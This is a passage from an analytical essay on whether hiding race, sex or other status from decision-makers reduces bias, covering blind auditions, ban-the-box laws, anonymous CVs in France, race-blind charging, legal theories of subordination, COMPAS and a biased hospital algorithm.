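Auditions are a nearly ideal setting for blindness. There was good reason to suspect bias. Candidates play set excerpts for five or ten minutes, which leaves little room for a recognizable style, and musicians told Goldin and Rouse that jurors who try to guess who is playing are usually wrong. The jury also doesn't need to know a violinist's sex to judge the playing. Goldin and Rouse also checked whether knowing a player's sex could have helped orchestras predict leaves of absence. Women took an average of 0.067 a year and men 0.061, but the difference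 was not statistically significant.

Goldin and Rouse collected audition records from eight orchestras, covering 7,065 musicians and 588 rounds from the late 1950s to 1995. In the simplest comparison, women did worse relative to men in rounds with a screen than in rounds without one. Goldin and Rouse thought that screens had attracted more women to audition, including weaker players, although they could not show this directly. They therefore compared each musician's results with and without a screen, using only musicians who had played the same kind of round both ways. The table gives the share of attempts in which these musicians advanced or, in the final, won.

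| Round | Women, screen | Women, no screen | Men, screen | Men, no screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary, no semifinal after it | 28.6% of 112 | 19.3% of 93 | 20.2% of 247 | 22.5% of 187 |
| Preliminary, semifinal after it | 20.0% of 20 | 13.3% of 15 | 8.3% of 12 | 0% of 8 |
| Semifinal | 38.5% of 65 | 56.8% of 44 | 36.8% of 68 | 29.5% of 44 |
| Final | 23.5% of 17 | 8.7% of 23 | 0% of 12 | 13.3% of 15 |

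In the finals, women won 4 of 17 attempts behind a screen and 2 of 23 without one, and the well-known claim that the screen made a woman several times likelier to win a final is based on similarly small numbers. In the first row, after adjustments for the year and other factors, the screen raised a woman's chance of advancing, relative to a man's, by an estimated 11 percentage points. The standard error was 6.7 points, so a 95 percent interval runs from about −2 to 24. For getting hired out of the whole audition, the estimated gain was about 1 point, with a standard error of 1.3. Women did worse behind the screen in the semifinals, and Goldin and Rouse suggest that juries who could see the players may have been trying to get more women into the final.

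They also used lists of 1,128 new members at eleven orchestras from 1970 to 1996. In this data, blind auditions raised the chance that a new member was a woman by 7.5 percentage points, though this estimate is also imprecise. An effect of that size would account for about 30 percent of the increase in women's share of new hires.

In 2019 the data scientist Jonatan Pallesen and the statistician Andrew Gelman pointed out how weak these results are, and Gelman concluded that the data were too noisy to support strong claims. Goldin and Rouse had acknowledged the large standard errors and the contrary result in the semifinals, and said they were relying on the evidence as a whole. People who cite the paper often omit those caveats. On balance, the estimates suggest that the screen helped women, but they are also compatible with a much smaller effect than the famous one, or with no effect.

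A newer experiment avoids the problem of who chooses to audition. The economist Haruka Uchida describes it in CEPR's *What hiding applicant names reveals about discrimination in evaluations* (2025). Uchida randomly assigned 245 reviewers at a computational neuroscience conference to see authors' names or to have them hidden. Two reviewers who saw the names and two who didn't scored each of 657 submissions. Hiding the names essentially eliminated the difference in acceptance rates between students and senior researchers, and it narrowed the gap in scores between applicants from top-20 institutions and everyone else. There was no significant change by gender.

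Uchida then followed the papers for five years. The blind reviewers' scores predicted citations and publication as well as the other reviewers' scores did, so the conference could accept more students without accepting worse papers. In a second experiment, reviewers were asked what they expected of each paper, and they were too pessimistic about papers by students. Being a student isn't a protected status, but bias against a protected group would work the same way, and hiding names would remove it the same way. The lack of a gender effect might mean that these reviewers had little gender bias.

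### When employers guess

A screen at an audition works badly if the jury can hear a candidate's high heels. Hiding criminal records from employers seems to have had a similar problem. By 2016, more than 20 US states and over 100 cities and counties had passed "ban the box" laws, which make employers wait until later in the hiring process to ask about convictions. The name refers to the box for convictions on application forms. One aim was to help Black men find work, since they are more likely than other applicants to have a record.

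These laws hide an applicant's criminal record but not their race. An employer who wants to avoid people with convictions can still see the applicant's name, and may infer race from it and use that to guess whether they have a record. Economists call this statistical discrimination, which means judging a person by their group's average because information about the person is missing.

*Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (Agan and Starr 2018) tested the effect of laws that bar employers from asking about criminal records on job applications. About 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men went to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after such laws took effect in 2015 (*Economics: Study Finds Employer Bias Increased After 'Ban-the-Box'*, Princeton Alumni Weekly). Some of the applicants had criminal records, and all had names strongly associated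 with either Black or white men. At employers that had asked about records, white applicants got 7 percent more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the laws and 45 percent more afterwards (43 percent in the published version of the study). The laws may still have helped people with records (*'Ban the Box' leads to increase in employer racial discrimination*, University of Michigan), but they hurt Black applicants without records, who had lost an easy way to show that they had none.

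In *Does "Ban the Box" Help or Hurt Low-Skilled Workers?*, Doleac and Hansen measured the laws' effect on employment rather than callbacks. Because places adopted the laws at different times, they could compare people there with similar people in places without a law. They found that, among young men with little education, the laws lowered the probability of having a job by 3.4 percentage points for Black men and 2.3 points for Hispanic men. This result is less certain than the one about callbacks, because when the economists Anne Burton and David Wasser later corrected mistakes in the list of laws, they still found the effect in one government survey but not in a larger one.

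Both studies are evidence against hiding one fact while leaving a rough substitute for it visible. They are weaker evidence against blindness in general, though they are sometimes cited that way. An employer who could see neither the record nor the name would have had much less to guess from, which suggests also hiding whatever people would use to guess the missing fact. A firm that removes names before a language model reads its applications has the same problem, perhaps a worse one, because the model may pick up clues that a person would miss.

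Hiding more facts about candidates works only while those facts stay hidden. As IZA World of Labor's *Anonymous job applications and hiring discrimination* points out, an employer learns who the candidates are at the interview, so discrimination may happen then instead. Orchestras' blind auditions had this weakness too. The orchestras used a screen in 84 percent of the preliminary rounds that Goldin and Rouse studied but in only 17 percent of the finals, where the conductor was almost always present.

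### Masking race in police reports

Prosecutors who decide whether to charge a suspect usually work from a police report and may never meet the person, so it is possible to hide race from them throughout the decision. But the report is written in ordinary prose, and a name, a description of someone's hair or the street where an officer made the arrest can reveal race.

Researchers at the Computational Policy Lab, then at Stanford, wrote software that finds and masks such details. Route Fifty's *Taking Race Out of Criminal Charges* (2021) follows Carolyn Palumbo, a prosecutor in Yolo County, California, as she reads a masked report about shoplifting at a market in the city of Davis. She could not tell which market it was, or the name, race or sex of "defendant 1", whom an officer had detained. The Computational Policy Lab's *Blind charging* describes the masking as close to the theoretical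 limit. Masking has a limit because a prosecutor must still read what the suspect allegedly did, and some allegations are more common against one group than another.

*Blind Justice: Algorithmically Masking Race in Charging Decisions* (2021), by Alex Chohlas-Wood and colleagues, describes the first use of the software, at a large district attorney's office. The masking made it hard for a reader to guess a suspect's race, but charging rates hardly changed. The researchers had expected this because they had found little evidence that prosecutors there treated suspects differently by race before the masking. In terms of the formula, the masking brought p close to the same value for everyone, but b was already near zero.

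We can't tell from that result what would happen in an office with biased prosecutors, and the developers think such offices exist. Stanford Impact Labs' *Evaluating and Scaling Race-blind Charging* cites evidence of racial bias in charging as the reason for the project. A masked report can also carry someone else's bias. If officers stop Black shoppers more often, or describe the same shove as an assault when the suspect is Black, the prosecutor still reads a report shaped by that bias, even with the names removed.

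In 2022, without waiting for stronger evidence, California passed a law requiring prosecutors across the state to adopt race-blind charging by 2025. *Justice without Sight?*, in the University of Miami Race & Social Justice Law Review, explains the procedure. A prosecutor first decides whether to charge based on the masked report, and a second review then uses the full report. Any change in the decision must be documented in the case record.

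The second review lets a prosecutor correct a decision that went wrong because the masking removed something important. It also gives a biased prosecutor another chance to act on the bias, but doing so leaves a record that others can examine. Offices may skip the masked review for some crimes. Hate crimes are one possible exclusion, which makes sense because it is hard to tell whether someone attacked a person for being Black without knowing the race of the people involved.

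Nobody has yet shown how California's statewide race-blind charging policy affects charging, but better evidence may be coming. Arnold Ventures' *Could AI Help Make Prosecutors' Decisions Race-Blind?* describes a randomized trial, funded by the foundation, in up to a dozen prosecutors' offices in California, Missouri and Washington. According to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their plans before running an experiment, the researchers will look for unintended harm as well as for a reduction in bias. No results appear to be public yet. In August 2026, the Commission on State Mandates approved a claim by the city of Sacramento and two counties in *Race-Blind Charging* (2026), under a process that local governments use to recover the cost of work the state requires of them.

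### Anonymous CVs in France

In France, hiding status made things worse for the people it was supposed to help. After the 2005 riots in the poor suburbs of Paris and other cities, parliament passed a law requiring firms with more than fifty employees to recruit from anonymous CVs. The government never issued the regulations needed to enforce it, and in 2009 the public employment service began a voluntary trial instead.

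Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon evaluated the trial in *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (2015). The following details come from *Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France (CV Anonymes)*, a summary by J-PAL, a research center that specializes in randomized experiments. The service invited firms to take part, and 62 percent agreed. An agent picked out suitable applicants for each vacancy, and the firm then received, at random, either ordinary CVs or CVs without the name, address, sex, nationality, photograph, age and family situation. The researchers followed 1,268 applicants for 598 jobs. They counted people as minority candidates if they were immigrants, had immigrant parents or lived in a deprived neighborhood.

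Minority candidates were 2.4 percentage points less likely than others to get an interview when CVs were ordinary, and 13 points less likely when they were anonymous. The gap in hiring also widened, by 3.7 points. The Connexion's *Anonymous CVs don't work* reports that a minority candidate's chance of an interview fell from 1 in 10 to 1 in 22, while everyone else's rose from 1 in 8 to 1 in 6.

Behaghel and colleagues offer two compatible explanations. One is that the firms that volunteered for the trial had been more likely to interview and hire minority candidates than the firms that declined. For these firms, b in the formula was negative, so anonymity removed an advantage they had been giving minority candidates.

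The other explanation concerns gaps in work history. Minority candidates in the trial had such gaps more often, and the participating firms tended to hold the gaps against them less than against other candidates. J-PAL's *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes* explains that removing names and addresses took away the information firms needed to put the gaps in context.

An invented example shows how this can happen even if the employer doesn't want to favor anyone. Suppose half the applicants in each group would do the job well. In the majority, 10 percent of the good workers and 30 percent of the poor ones have a long gap in their work history. Minority applicants take longer to find work however good they are, so 40 percent of the good ones and 50 percent of the poor ones have a gap. An employer who knows each applicant's group can work out that, among applicants with a gap, 25 percent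 of those in the majority (10 out of 40) and 44 percent of those in the minority (40 out of 90) are good workers.

If a fifth of all applicants belong to the minority, an employer who can't see the group has to give everyone with a gap the same 32 percent. Suppose employers interview anyone above 40 percent. An employer who knows the applicant's group then interviews the minority applicant with a gap, while an employer who doesn't know it rejects them. Both employers reject the majority applicant with a gap.

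It is hard to say how much of the French result came from firms wanting to help minority candidates and how much from firms reading their CVs more accurately, and the difference affects how one judges the trial. Someone who thinks applicants have a right to a decision that ignores where their parents were born could call it a success, because firms with anonymous CVs treated similar CVs alike. But if the firms had only been interpreting gaps in CVs correctly, anonymity made their judgment of each applicant worse and mostly harmed the applicants the law was meant to protect.

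The trial also does not show what a compulsory rule would do, because participation was voluntary and firms that discriminate against minority candidates had good reason not to take part. The government nevertheless abandoned the policy in 2015, partly because of these results.

### Where the practical argument stops

A person who wants to hide status in order to protect people has no reason to keep hiding it where that hurts them. At the French firms that volunteered, minority applicants got more interviews when their names were left on the CVs than when they were removed. Someone who believes in a duty to ignore status can accept the lost interviews because they think removing the names is right, but someone who wanted the names removed because of the expected results should want those firms to see them.

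The decision is harder for a government that can't tell which firms are biased. At the volunteer firms, anonymous CVs reduced minority candidates' interviews by about 5.5 per 100 applications, from 1 in 10 to 1 in 22. Suppose these candidates would gain 5 per 100 at biased firms. A compulsory rule would help them overall only if a little more than half of their applications went to biased firms. Nobody has measured the gain at the firms that declined, so the true break-even share could be well above or below half. A defender of the rule can reasonably say that the French trial doesn't refute it, but needs evidence about those firms and can't just assume that hiding status is fairer.

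A government or a firm can also hide status for part of a decision. An employer could rate work samples without names, as juries listen to a violinist behind a screen, and then read the work histories with the names attached. This would keep prejudice out of the rating of samples, where knowing a candidate's status doesn't help, while letting the employer consider status as context for the histories. Whether it would work depends on how biased each employer is when reading the histories.

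Checking whether hiding applicants' status reduces bias requires someone to know that status. Goldin and Rouse could study the effect of audition screens only because they were able to work out from the names which musicians were women. Hertwig and colleagues call for the same kind of check on algorithms, and say that nobody should assume a blind algorithm is unbiased until it has been tested in actual use. So an organization that hides status from its recruiters for practical reasons should still record it separately, and be ready to restore the names if the record shows that hiding them did harm.

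## The case that ignoring status preserves existing inequality

If earlier employers turned women away, a woman applying for a job may have a short work record, and a recruiter who doesn't know her sex still sees that record. Critics of blindness argue that when past injustice has made people's records unequal, a decision-maker who treats equal records equally preserves the inequality. Their argument doesn't depend on the recruiter being prejudiced or the record being false. Lawyers developed it in disputes about segregated schools and employment tests, and researchers later examined prediction tools that produced unequal results without using race.

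### Fiss on groups

In "Groups and the Equal Protection Clause" (1976), the legal scholar Owen Fiss criticized how courts read the Fourteenth Amendment's equal protection guarantee. Under what he called the antidiscrimination principle, a judge asks how well the trait a government uses to sort people fits the government's purpose. If a city wants careful bus drivers and bars Black applicants, the trait fits badly, because the ban keeps out many careful drivers and lets in many careless ones. Fiss understood that judges liked this test because it seems to be a matter of logic about how the state treats individuals, which lets them apply it without saying who ought to have what.

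He thought the principle was too limited. A college that reserves places for Black students and one that refuses to admit them both sort applicants by race, and testing how well each policy fits its purpose gives a judge little reason to treat the two differently. An employment test that most Black applicants fail doesn't sort by race, and it fits its purpose well if it identifies good workers. A judge who follows the principle may therefore strike down a policy that would improve the position of Black Americans and uphold one that keeps it low.

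Fiss wanted judges to think about social groups instead. He defined a social group as having an identity of its own, so people can talk about it over centuries without having particular members in mind. Its members define themselves partly by belonging to it, and their standing rises and falls with the group's. Black Americans were his main example. The people in one tax bracket are not a social group, since the bracket exists only in the tax code. Fiss reserved special protection for groups that have long been at the bottom of society and have little political power to change that.

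Fiss wanted judges to ask whether a practice "aggravates (or perpetuates?) the subordinate position of a specially disadvantaged group" (quoted in Eidelson, 2021, *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*). The question mark is Fiss's own, and it matters because a practice can perpetuate a group's position without aggravating it. An accurate employment test, for example, may leave Black applicants' position unchanged. If only aggravation counts, many blind rules are acceptable.

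It is also hard to say which groups qualify. Aleinikoff, in *First Class*, lists groups that Fiss's critics raise, including elderly people, disabled people, gay people and the poor. Campos (2008), in *Subordination and the Fortuity of Our Circumstances*, tries to avoid the problem by asking about social positions. On his account, people are subordinated when society assigns them a position that they can hardly leave and that shapes their prospects although it morally shouldn't. This gives judges something to look for, but they would still have to decide how much disadvantage is enough. The Supreme Court never took up the task. Campos notes that only weeks after Fiss's article came out, the Court refused to judge constitutional claims by unequal effects alone.

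### Neutral rules after segregation

The legal historian Reva Siegel disputes the claim that color-blindness was what the civil rights movement won. In an excerpt on Legal History Blog (*Siegel, "Equality Divided"*, 2013), she argues that the current constitutional rules were not "in" Brown v. Board of Education, the 1954 decision against segregated schools, although judges often cite Brown for them. Under those rules, courts are very suspicious of any open use of race, even to help minorities, while someone harmed by a rule that doesn't mention race must prove that officials intended the harm. Siegel says judges made these rules during decades of conflict over civil rights.

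A 1971 Supreme Court case supports the argument that ignoring race can preserve inequality. North Carolina had passed a law forbidding school boards to assign any pupil to a school on account of race. The Court unanimously struck it down as an obstacle to carrying out Brown v. Board of Education (1954), because a board ordered to break up a segregated system could not do so without considering race.

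In "Why Equal Protection No Longer Protects" (1997), Siegel described what she called "preservation through transformation". When a social hierarchy comes under attack, its defenders often replace the old rules with new ones that have more respectable justifications but preserve much of the hierarchy. Nineteenth-century American courts stopped recognizing a husband's right to beat his wife, but many then cited the privacy of the home as a reason not to punish him. After the Fifteenth Amendment barred states from denying the vote because of race, Oklahoma required a literacy test and exempted anyone whose ancestors could vote at the start of 1866, when hardly any Black Americans could. A clerk could apply that exemption without knowing a voter's race, so it satisfies f(x,0) = f(x,1).

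The Supreme Court struck down Oklahoma's exemption in 1915, and most defenders of color-blindness would be glad, since the exemption's purpose was obvious. Siegel's history is a good reason not to assume that a hierarchy has ended because the rules no longer mention it, though it doesn't show that every neutral rule hides one.

Another law professor, Neil Gotanda, argues in *A Critique of "Our Constitution Is Color-Blind"* (1991) that the mistake lies in what judges mean by "race". He finds four meanings in the Supreme Court's opinions: status-race, a mark of inferiority; formal-race, a bare label for skin color or ancestry; historical-race, which includes past and continuing subordination; and culture-race, a community's shared traditions. Color-blind arguments rely on formal-race, which Gotanda defines by its "unconnectedness" to wealth, schooling or anything else in a person's life. Formal-race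 closely resembles Mills's imagined "quace", an official label that affects nothing.

Gotanda objects that a judge who thinks of race this way will see the link between being Black and having poor housing as a coincidence, or as a housing problem with no history. His main example is Richmond, Virginia, which required its building contractors to subcontract at least 30 percent of each contract's value to minority-owned firms. About half of Richmond's residents were Black, and minority firms had received less than 1 percent of the city's prime construction contracts. In 1989 the Supreme Court struck the program down under the same strict test it uses for laws meant to harm a race, a result Gotanda calls perverse.

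He also argues that people can't really follow a rule of not recognizing race, since they have to notice it to ignore it. That is a fair point about a judge or a recruiter, but a computer program can lack information about race. His complaint about unconnectedness applies well to programs, because a model that receives a low credit score has no information about why the score is low.

### How an old injustice gets through a neutral rule

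In 1969 the Supreme Court stopped Gaston County, North Carolina, from requiring voters to pass a literacy test. Because the county had long sent Black children to inferior segregated schools, the Court said, even an impartial test "would serve only to perpetuate these inequities in a different form". Two years later, in Griggs v. Duke Power, it applied similar reasoning to a power company that required a high school diploma for its better jobs without showing that the work needed one. In the 1960 census, 34 percent of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12 percent of Black men.

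Fiss (2019), in *The Accumulation of Disadvantages*, calls the idea behind these decisions the theory of cumulative responsibility, and summarizes the facts it rests on as "inequality begets inequality". The inference has four steps:

1. An injustice leaves members of a group with less of something, such as schooling, savings or experience.
2. A later decision-maker rewards people for having it, using the same standard for everyone.
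3. Members of the group therefore get fewer jobs or loans than they would have got without the injustice.
4. Jobs and loans help people get schooling, savings and experience, so these people, or their children, start behind again.

The equation for blindness doesn't prevent any of this, because it restricts how a decision-maker uses x but not the process that produced x.

The first three steps are hard to deny where the history is clear. The fourth is less certain, because if each generation closes most of the gap it inherits, the inequality would fade under a blind rule. "Group Inequality" (2014), by the economists Samuel Bowles, Glenn Loury and Rajiv Sethi, uses a mathematical model of two equally able groups whose employers do not discriminate. In the model, people gain skills more easily when the people around them are skilled. The groups can become equal if they mix enough, but the gap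 can last indefinitely if people mostly know members of their own group.

In *The Imperative of Integration* (2010), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that segregation is a main cause of continuing racial inequality in the United States. People hear about jobs, borrow money and learn how institutions work through people they know, so a segregated group has less access to all of these. Segregation also means that people outside the group see Black poverty from a distance. They tend to blame it on the character of the poor, which gives them another reason to keep away.

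Anderson says that color-blindness confuses ancestry with the effects of being treated as a member of a race. A person's ancestry explains nothing about her ability, but being treated as Black explains a good deal about where she lives, whom she knows and what others expect of her. A college that considers race in order to integrate its classes relies on these effects and need not believe anything about ancestry. Krishnamurthy's *Anderson on Democratic Ideals and Racial Integration* explains that Anderson also sees integration as part of democracy itself, which requires citizens of all backgrounds to deal with each other as equals in public institutions, though friendship and marriage stay voluntary. In a lecture covered by University Times' *CRSP lecturer*, Anderson said that several remedies, including color-blindness and stricter enforcement of antidiscrimination law, are illusory without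 integration.

Some evidence suggests that integration helps. The economist Rucker Johnson (2011) compared children who went to school before and after courts ordered their districts to desegregate. Black children who spent more years in desegregated schools earned more and were healthier as adults, and white children did no worse. But desegregation also gave Black pupils smaller classes and better-funded schools, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from integration itself. The philosopher Tommie Shelby has criticized Anderson's proposal for integration, partly because it would put a heavy burden on Black people who might prefer to live and organize among themselves.

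Eidelson objects to inequality in the United States following race and sex now, because a visible pattern encourages stereotypes and concentrates hardship in particular neighborhoods. He believes the case for breaking up the pattern does not depend on history and would be just as strong if the pattern had arisen innocently. He adds that an employer who somehow knew which applicants would perform best, and hired exactly those people, would still reproduce the pattern.

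Real predictions make this worse. Suppose a woman applying to the call center would be one of its ten best workers, but her file differs from those of earlier successful workers because she spent years out of work. The model will probably rank her below a man who would do equally well but has a more typical file. Women will then make up a smaller share of the top-ranked applicants than of the applicants who would do the job best.

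Eidelson's argument is about consequences, so it can also count against a status-aware rule. He imagines a bank that relaxes its criteria so that more Black applicants get mortgages. If many of the new borrowers lose their homes and end up worse off than before, the pattern of inequality may get worse, and the bank should have kept its original criteria.

### Compounding an injustice

Eidelson's argument concerns society as a whole, and it doesn't show that the woman at the call center has been wronged. In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, the law professor Deborah Hellman (2020) argues that people like this woman sometimes are wronged. Her principle is that we have a moral reason not to do something if it will compound an earlier injustice. Someone compounds an injustice by taking it, or its immediate effects, as a reason for a decision that makes the victim still worse off.

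Hellman's clearest example is Amy, whose partner has abused her. Abused women are more likely to die in the coming year, so a life insurer that prices by risk will charge Amy more. Even if its figures are accurate, the insurer has used the abuse against her and added a financial cost to it. In another example, Aliyah can't get a job because she lacks skills that her underfunded school never taught her. The employer cares only about skills and may know nothing about the school, but Hellman thinks the employer still bears some responsibility for deepening the injustice.

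In *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (2017), Hellman first developed the principle that we should avoid compounding injustice, starting from a 1969 case about a paper mill. The mill had kept its better jobs for white workers. After it opened them to everyone, it based promotions on time worked in those jobs, so Black workers had no seniority to count. The court ordered the mill to change the system.

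Hellman also distinguishes two kinds of data that people tend to lump together as biased. If sexist managers gave women poor reviews, the data are wrong about the women, and better data would help. Aliyah's test results, by contrast, are correct. Hellman expects inaccurate data to become less of a problem as firms collect better data, which leaves accurate data like Aliyah's as the more lasting problem.

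Hellman limits what the principle requires. Other reasons can outweigh it, and it may make a difference only for applicants who fall just short. An insurer that spares Amy the higher price could lose customers to competitors that don't, so the state may have to forbid all insurers from using abuse histories. A lender often can't know whether injustice explains a particular applicant's low income, and Hellman says the principle carries less weight when injustice is a less likely explanation. She is also unsure whether people have a similar duty about misfortunes that nobody caused.

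Eidelson accepts that something is wrong in Amy's case but doubts that the explanation extends to Aliyah's. If a parole board uses a personality test that predicts violence, a prisoner might do badly on it because he was abused as a child. Eidelson thinks the board is not exploiting the abuse, because it would use the same test in a world without child abuse. In his view, it owes this prisoner only what it owes others who are equally badly off and equally dangerous. Hellman replies that their intuitions may simply differ. Eidelson's objection is strongest where a fact would predict the outcome even in a just society, as skills would for most jobs. He also points out that Hellman's principle can't explain what is wrong with an unnecessary height requirement for prison guards, which excludes many women although no earlier injustice made them short.

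Hellman's principle only partly supports the case against blindness. It supports considering status when that would help to identify victims of injustice, but ignoring it when it would count against them. For example, women may repay loans less reliably on average because employers underpay them. If so, a lender who marks a woman down for her sex compounds that injustice, so under Hellman's principle the lender should ignore her sex. But the principle may also require the lender to penalize her less for her low income, and knowing that she is a woman helps the lender do that.

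### COMPAS

COMPAS, a tool made by a company then called Northpointe, scores defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to commit another crime. It used a long questionnaire and criminal records, and took account of sex but not race. For *Machine Bias* (2016), the ProPublica journalists Julia Angwin, Jeff Larson, Surya Mattu and Lauren Kirchner obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was charged with a new crime within two years. They counted anyone who scored 5 or more as flagged as likely to reoffend.

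| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged, among those who did not reoffend (false positives) | 45% | 23% |
| Not flagged, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasized the second and third rows. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely to be flagged as white defendants. Northpointe's researchers replied that the last row was the right one to look at, because a judge who sees a flag needs to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend. Flagged defendants in both groups reoffended at about the same rate.

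Both sides had the arithmetic right, and no tool could have satisfied them both. Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each, and half of the first group and 30 percent of the second will reoffend. A tool flags 60 percent of the reoffenders in each group, and 60 percent of the people it flags in each group reoffend. In the first group it correctly flags 300 people, so it must wrongly flag 200 of the 500 who would not reoffend, or 40 percent. In the second it correctly flags 180 and wrongly flags 120 of 700, or 17 percent. In general, if p is the base rate, t the share of reoffenders flagged and v the share of flagged people who reoffend, the false positive rate is t × (1 − v)/v × p/(1 − p). If t and v are the same for both groups and p is not, the false positive rates must differ, unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly. Alexandra Chouldechova proved this in 2017, and Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil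 Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had proved a similar result for scores in 2016.

The impossibility result doesn't determine which measure a court should prefer. Someone who follows Fiss would ask how the flags affect the position of Black Americans and why the base rates differ. Part of the difference may be measurement error, because COMPAS was judged against new charges, and police may be more likely to arrest a Black person than a white person for the same offense. Part of it probably reflects real differences in offending that poverty and segregation help to produce. The table doesn't show how much each contributes. It also doesn't show that blindness caused the gap in false positive rates, since adding race to the formula would not necessarily close it. The county could equalize those rates by flagging Black defendants only at a higher score than white defendants, but that rule would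 be status-aware, and a flag would no longer mean the same thing for both groups.

In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that people recruited online predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS after reading a short description of each defendant. In 2019 the economist Matias Barenstein discovered that ProPublica had kept too many reoffenders in its data, which raised the overall reoffending rate from about 36 percent to 45 percent. The mistake affects the first and last rows of the table but hardly changes the error rates that made the story famous. In 2020 the Pretrial Justice Institute, which had promoted risk scores as a fairer alternative to cash bail, withdrew its support for them because of concerns about racial inequality.

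### The hospital algorithm

In "Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations" (2019), Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and Sendhil Mullainathan found a clearer fault in a commercial program that many American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from a dedicated nurse. The program did not use race. It predicted how much each patient would cost in the coming year, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

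At one large hospital, Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the score that led the hospital to automatically consider patients for the extra care, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. This happened because the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of conditions, partly because Black patients had more trouble getting care. The program predicted costs quite accurately for both groups, so it scored Black patients as healthier than they were.

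The researchers then trained new versions, again without race as an input, to predict different targets. Black patients made up 14 percent of the highest-risk group when the target was cost and 27 percent when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The researchers also worked with the manufacturer on a target that combined health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84 percent. Soon after the study appeared, New York's regulators wrote to the company that owned the program. In 2024 the US health department issued a rule requiring health providers to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination resulting from such tools.

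### Replies from defenders of blindness

The hospital study supports defenders of blindness, because the fault was in the formula's target and the researchers fixed most of it without letting the formula use race. Much the same may be true of COMPAS, to the extent that the trouble comes from counting arrests instead of crimes. Neither case therefore proves that a fair formula must include race. But the researchers could find the fault only because they had the patients' race on record, so this defense covers a blind formula but not an institution that keeps no such records. Fixing the target also wouldn't help Aliyah. Her employer already measures the right thing correctly, and she still loses the job because of her school.

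Defenders can accept that and deny that it makes the employer's rule unjust. Groups differ in age, interests and where they live, so no employer should expect equal results from them. The economist Thomas Sowell points out that firstborn children are overrepresented among winners of academic honors, even compared with their own siblings. In *Indirect Discrimination Is Not Necessarily Unjust*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that losing out on one benefit isn't unjust if the overall distribution is fair. He also argues that justice is owed to individuals, and that group averages conceal how well or badly particular members are doing. He warns that if unequal results were unjust in themselves, making the better-off group worse off would be an improvement even if it helped no one. His definition of treating people as individuals, however, counts against blindness.

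These points defeat the view that any gap between groups is an injustice, but Fiss, Anderson and Eidelson object only to gaps that keep a disadvantaged group at the bottom. Eidelson does so because of what happens to individuals when such gaps persist. The gap between firstborns and their younger siblings is not of this kind, since nobody treats younger siblings as a lower caste. The critics do have to show in each case that a gap is of the harmful kind and that changing the rule would reduce it.

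The hardest objection concerns who must bear the burden of correcting the inequality. Fiss imagines the head of a firm asking, "Why me?", since the firm didn't run the bad schools. He answers that the firm is responsible for how it selects its own workers, and that every member of a society, even one "born yesterday", has a duty to help end a caste system. *Second Redemption, Third Reconstruction*, a response to Fiss, notes that "responsibility" can mean having caused something or having an obligation to deal with it. Fiss needs to show only the obligation. His answer works well for the firm in Griggs, which had to pay for a better test but never had to hire anyone who couldn't do the job.

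It works less well for a white applicant from a poor family who loses a place to a Black applicant from a rich one. He didn't cause the inequality, may have gained little from it, and bears a burden that his better-off neighbors avoid. Campos concedes that ending subordination will burden innocent people, but argues that everyone has a reason to make reasonable sacrifices because anyone could have been born into a subordinated position. That explains why the applicant should contribute something, but not why so much of the burden should fall on him. Better tax-funded schools and job training would spread the burden much more widely, as would Hellman's idea of charging all of an insurer's customers slightly more so that Amy doesn't pay extra. A critic of blindness who wants to reserve places for a group needs to show that such measures would be too slow or too weak.

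## The case that accurate and fair prediction needs to know status

Even someone who rejects every theory about what society owes to groups can object to blind rules, because such rules can misjudge individuals. The same fact can mean different things in different groups, so a decision-maker who doesn't know a person's group will misread some people's files. The people harmed by these errors vary from case to case. In medicine, where researchers have measured the errors most carefully, they often make less difference than one would expect.

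### Three arrests and one income

Suppose the police often arrest Black men for minor violations but let white men go for the same ones. Three past arrests are then weaker evidence of danger in a Black man's record than in a white man's. Nyarko, Goel and Sommers take this argument from the law professor Sandra Mayson in *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning*. They add that car insurers who count speeding tickets could similarly overestimate the risk of Black and Hispanic drivers, if police ticket those drivers more readily.

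Take 100 people from group A and 100 from group B, all with three arrests and otherwise identical files. If released before trial, 20 people in group A and 40 in group B will reoffend. A model that doesn't use group membership can only assign all 200 the average risk, 30 percent, so a court that detains everyone at 25 percent or above will jail them all. A model that uses group membership assigns a risk of 20 percent to group A and 40 percent to group B, so the court releases everyone in group A. That frees 80 people who will not reoffend and 20 who will, a ratio of four to one. A court with a 25 percent threshold is willing to accept three to one.

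The blind score also depends on who else has a similar file. If s is the share of group A among people with three arrests, the blind score is

s × 20% + (1 − s) × 40%.

When s is one half, the score is 30 percent. If the police arrested enough additional people from group A to raise s to 0.8, the score would fall to 24 percent. The court would then release everyone, including the members of group B, who would be as dangerous as before.

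Now suppose that at a certain income, 70 percent of group A and 90 percent of group B repay their loans, perhaps because families in group A have less savings to fall back on. The lender requires at least a 75 percent chance of repayment. A blind lender scores everyone at 80 percent and lends to them all. A status-aware lender refuses group A, including the 70 in every 100 who would have repaid.

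So blindness hurts group A in court and helps it at the bank, but the lender loses money on group A's loans. If the lender breaks even at a 75 percent repayment rate, each default loses three times what a repaid loan earns. Counting the gain from a repaid loan as 1, the blind lender loses 20 on the hundred borrowers in group A (70 minus 90) and covers that loss from the 60 it makes on the hundred in group B (90 minus 30).

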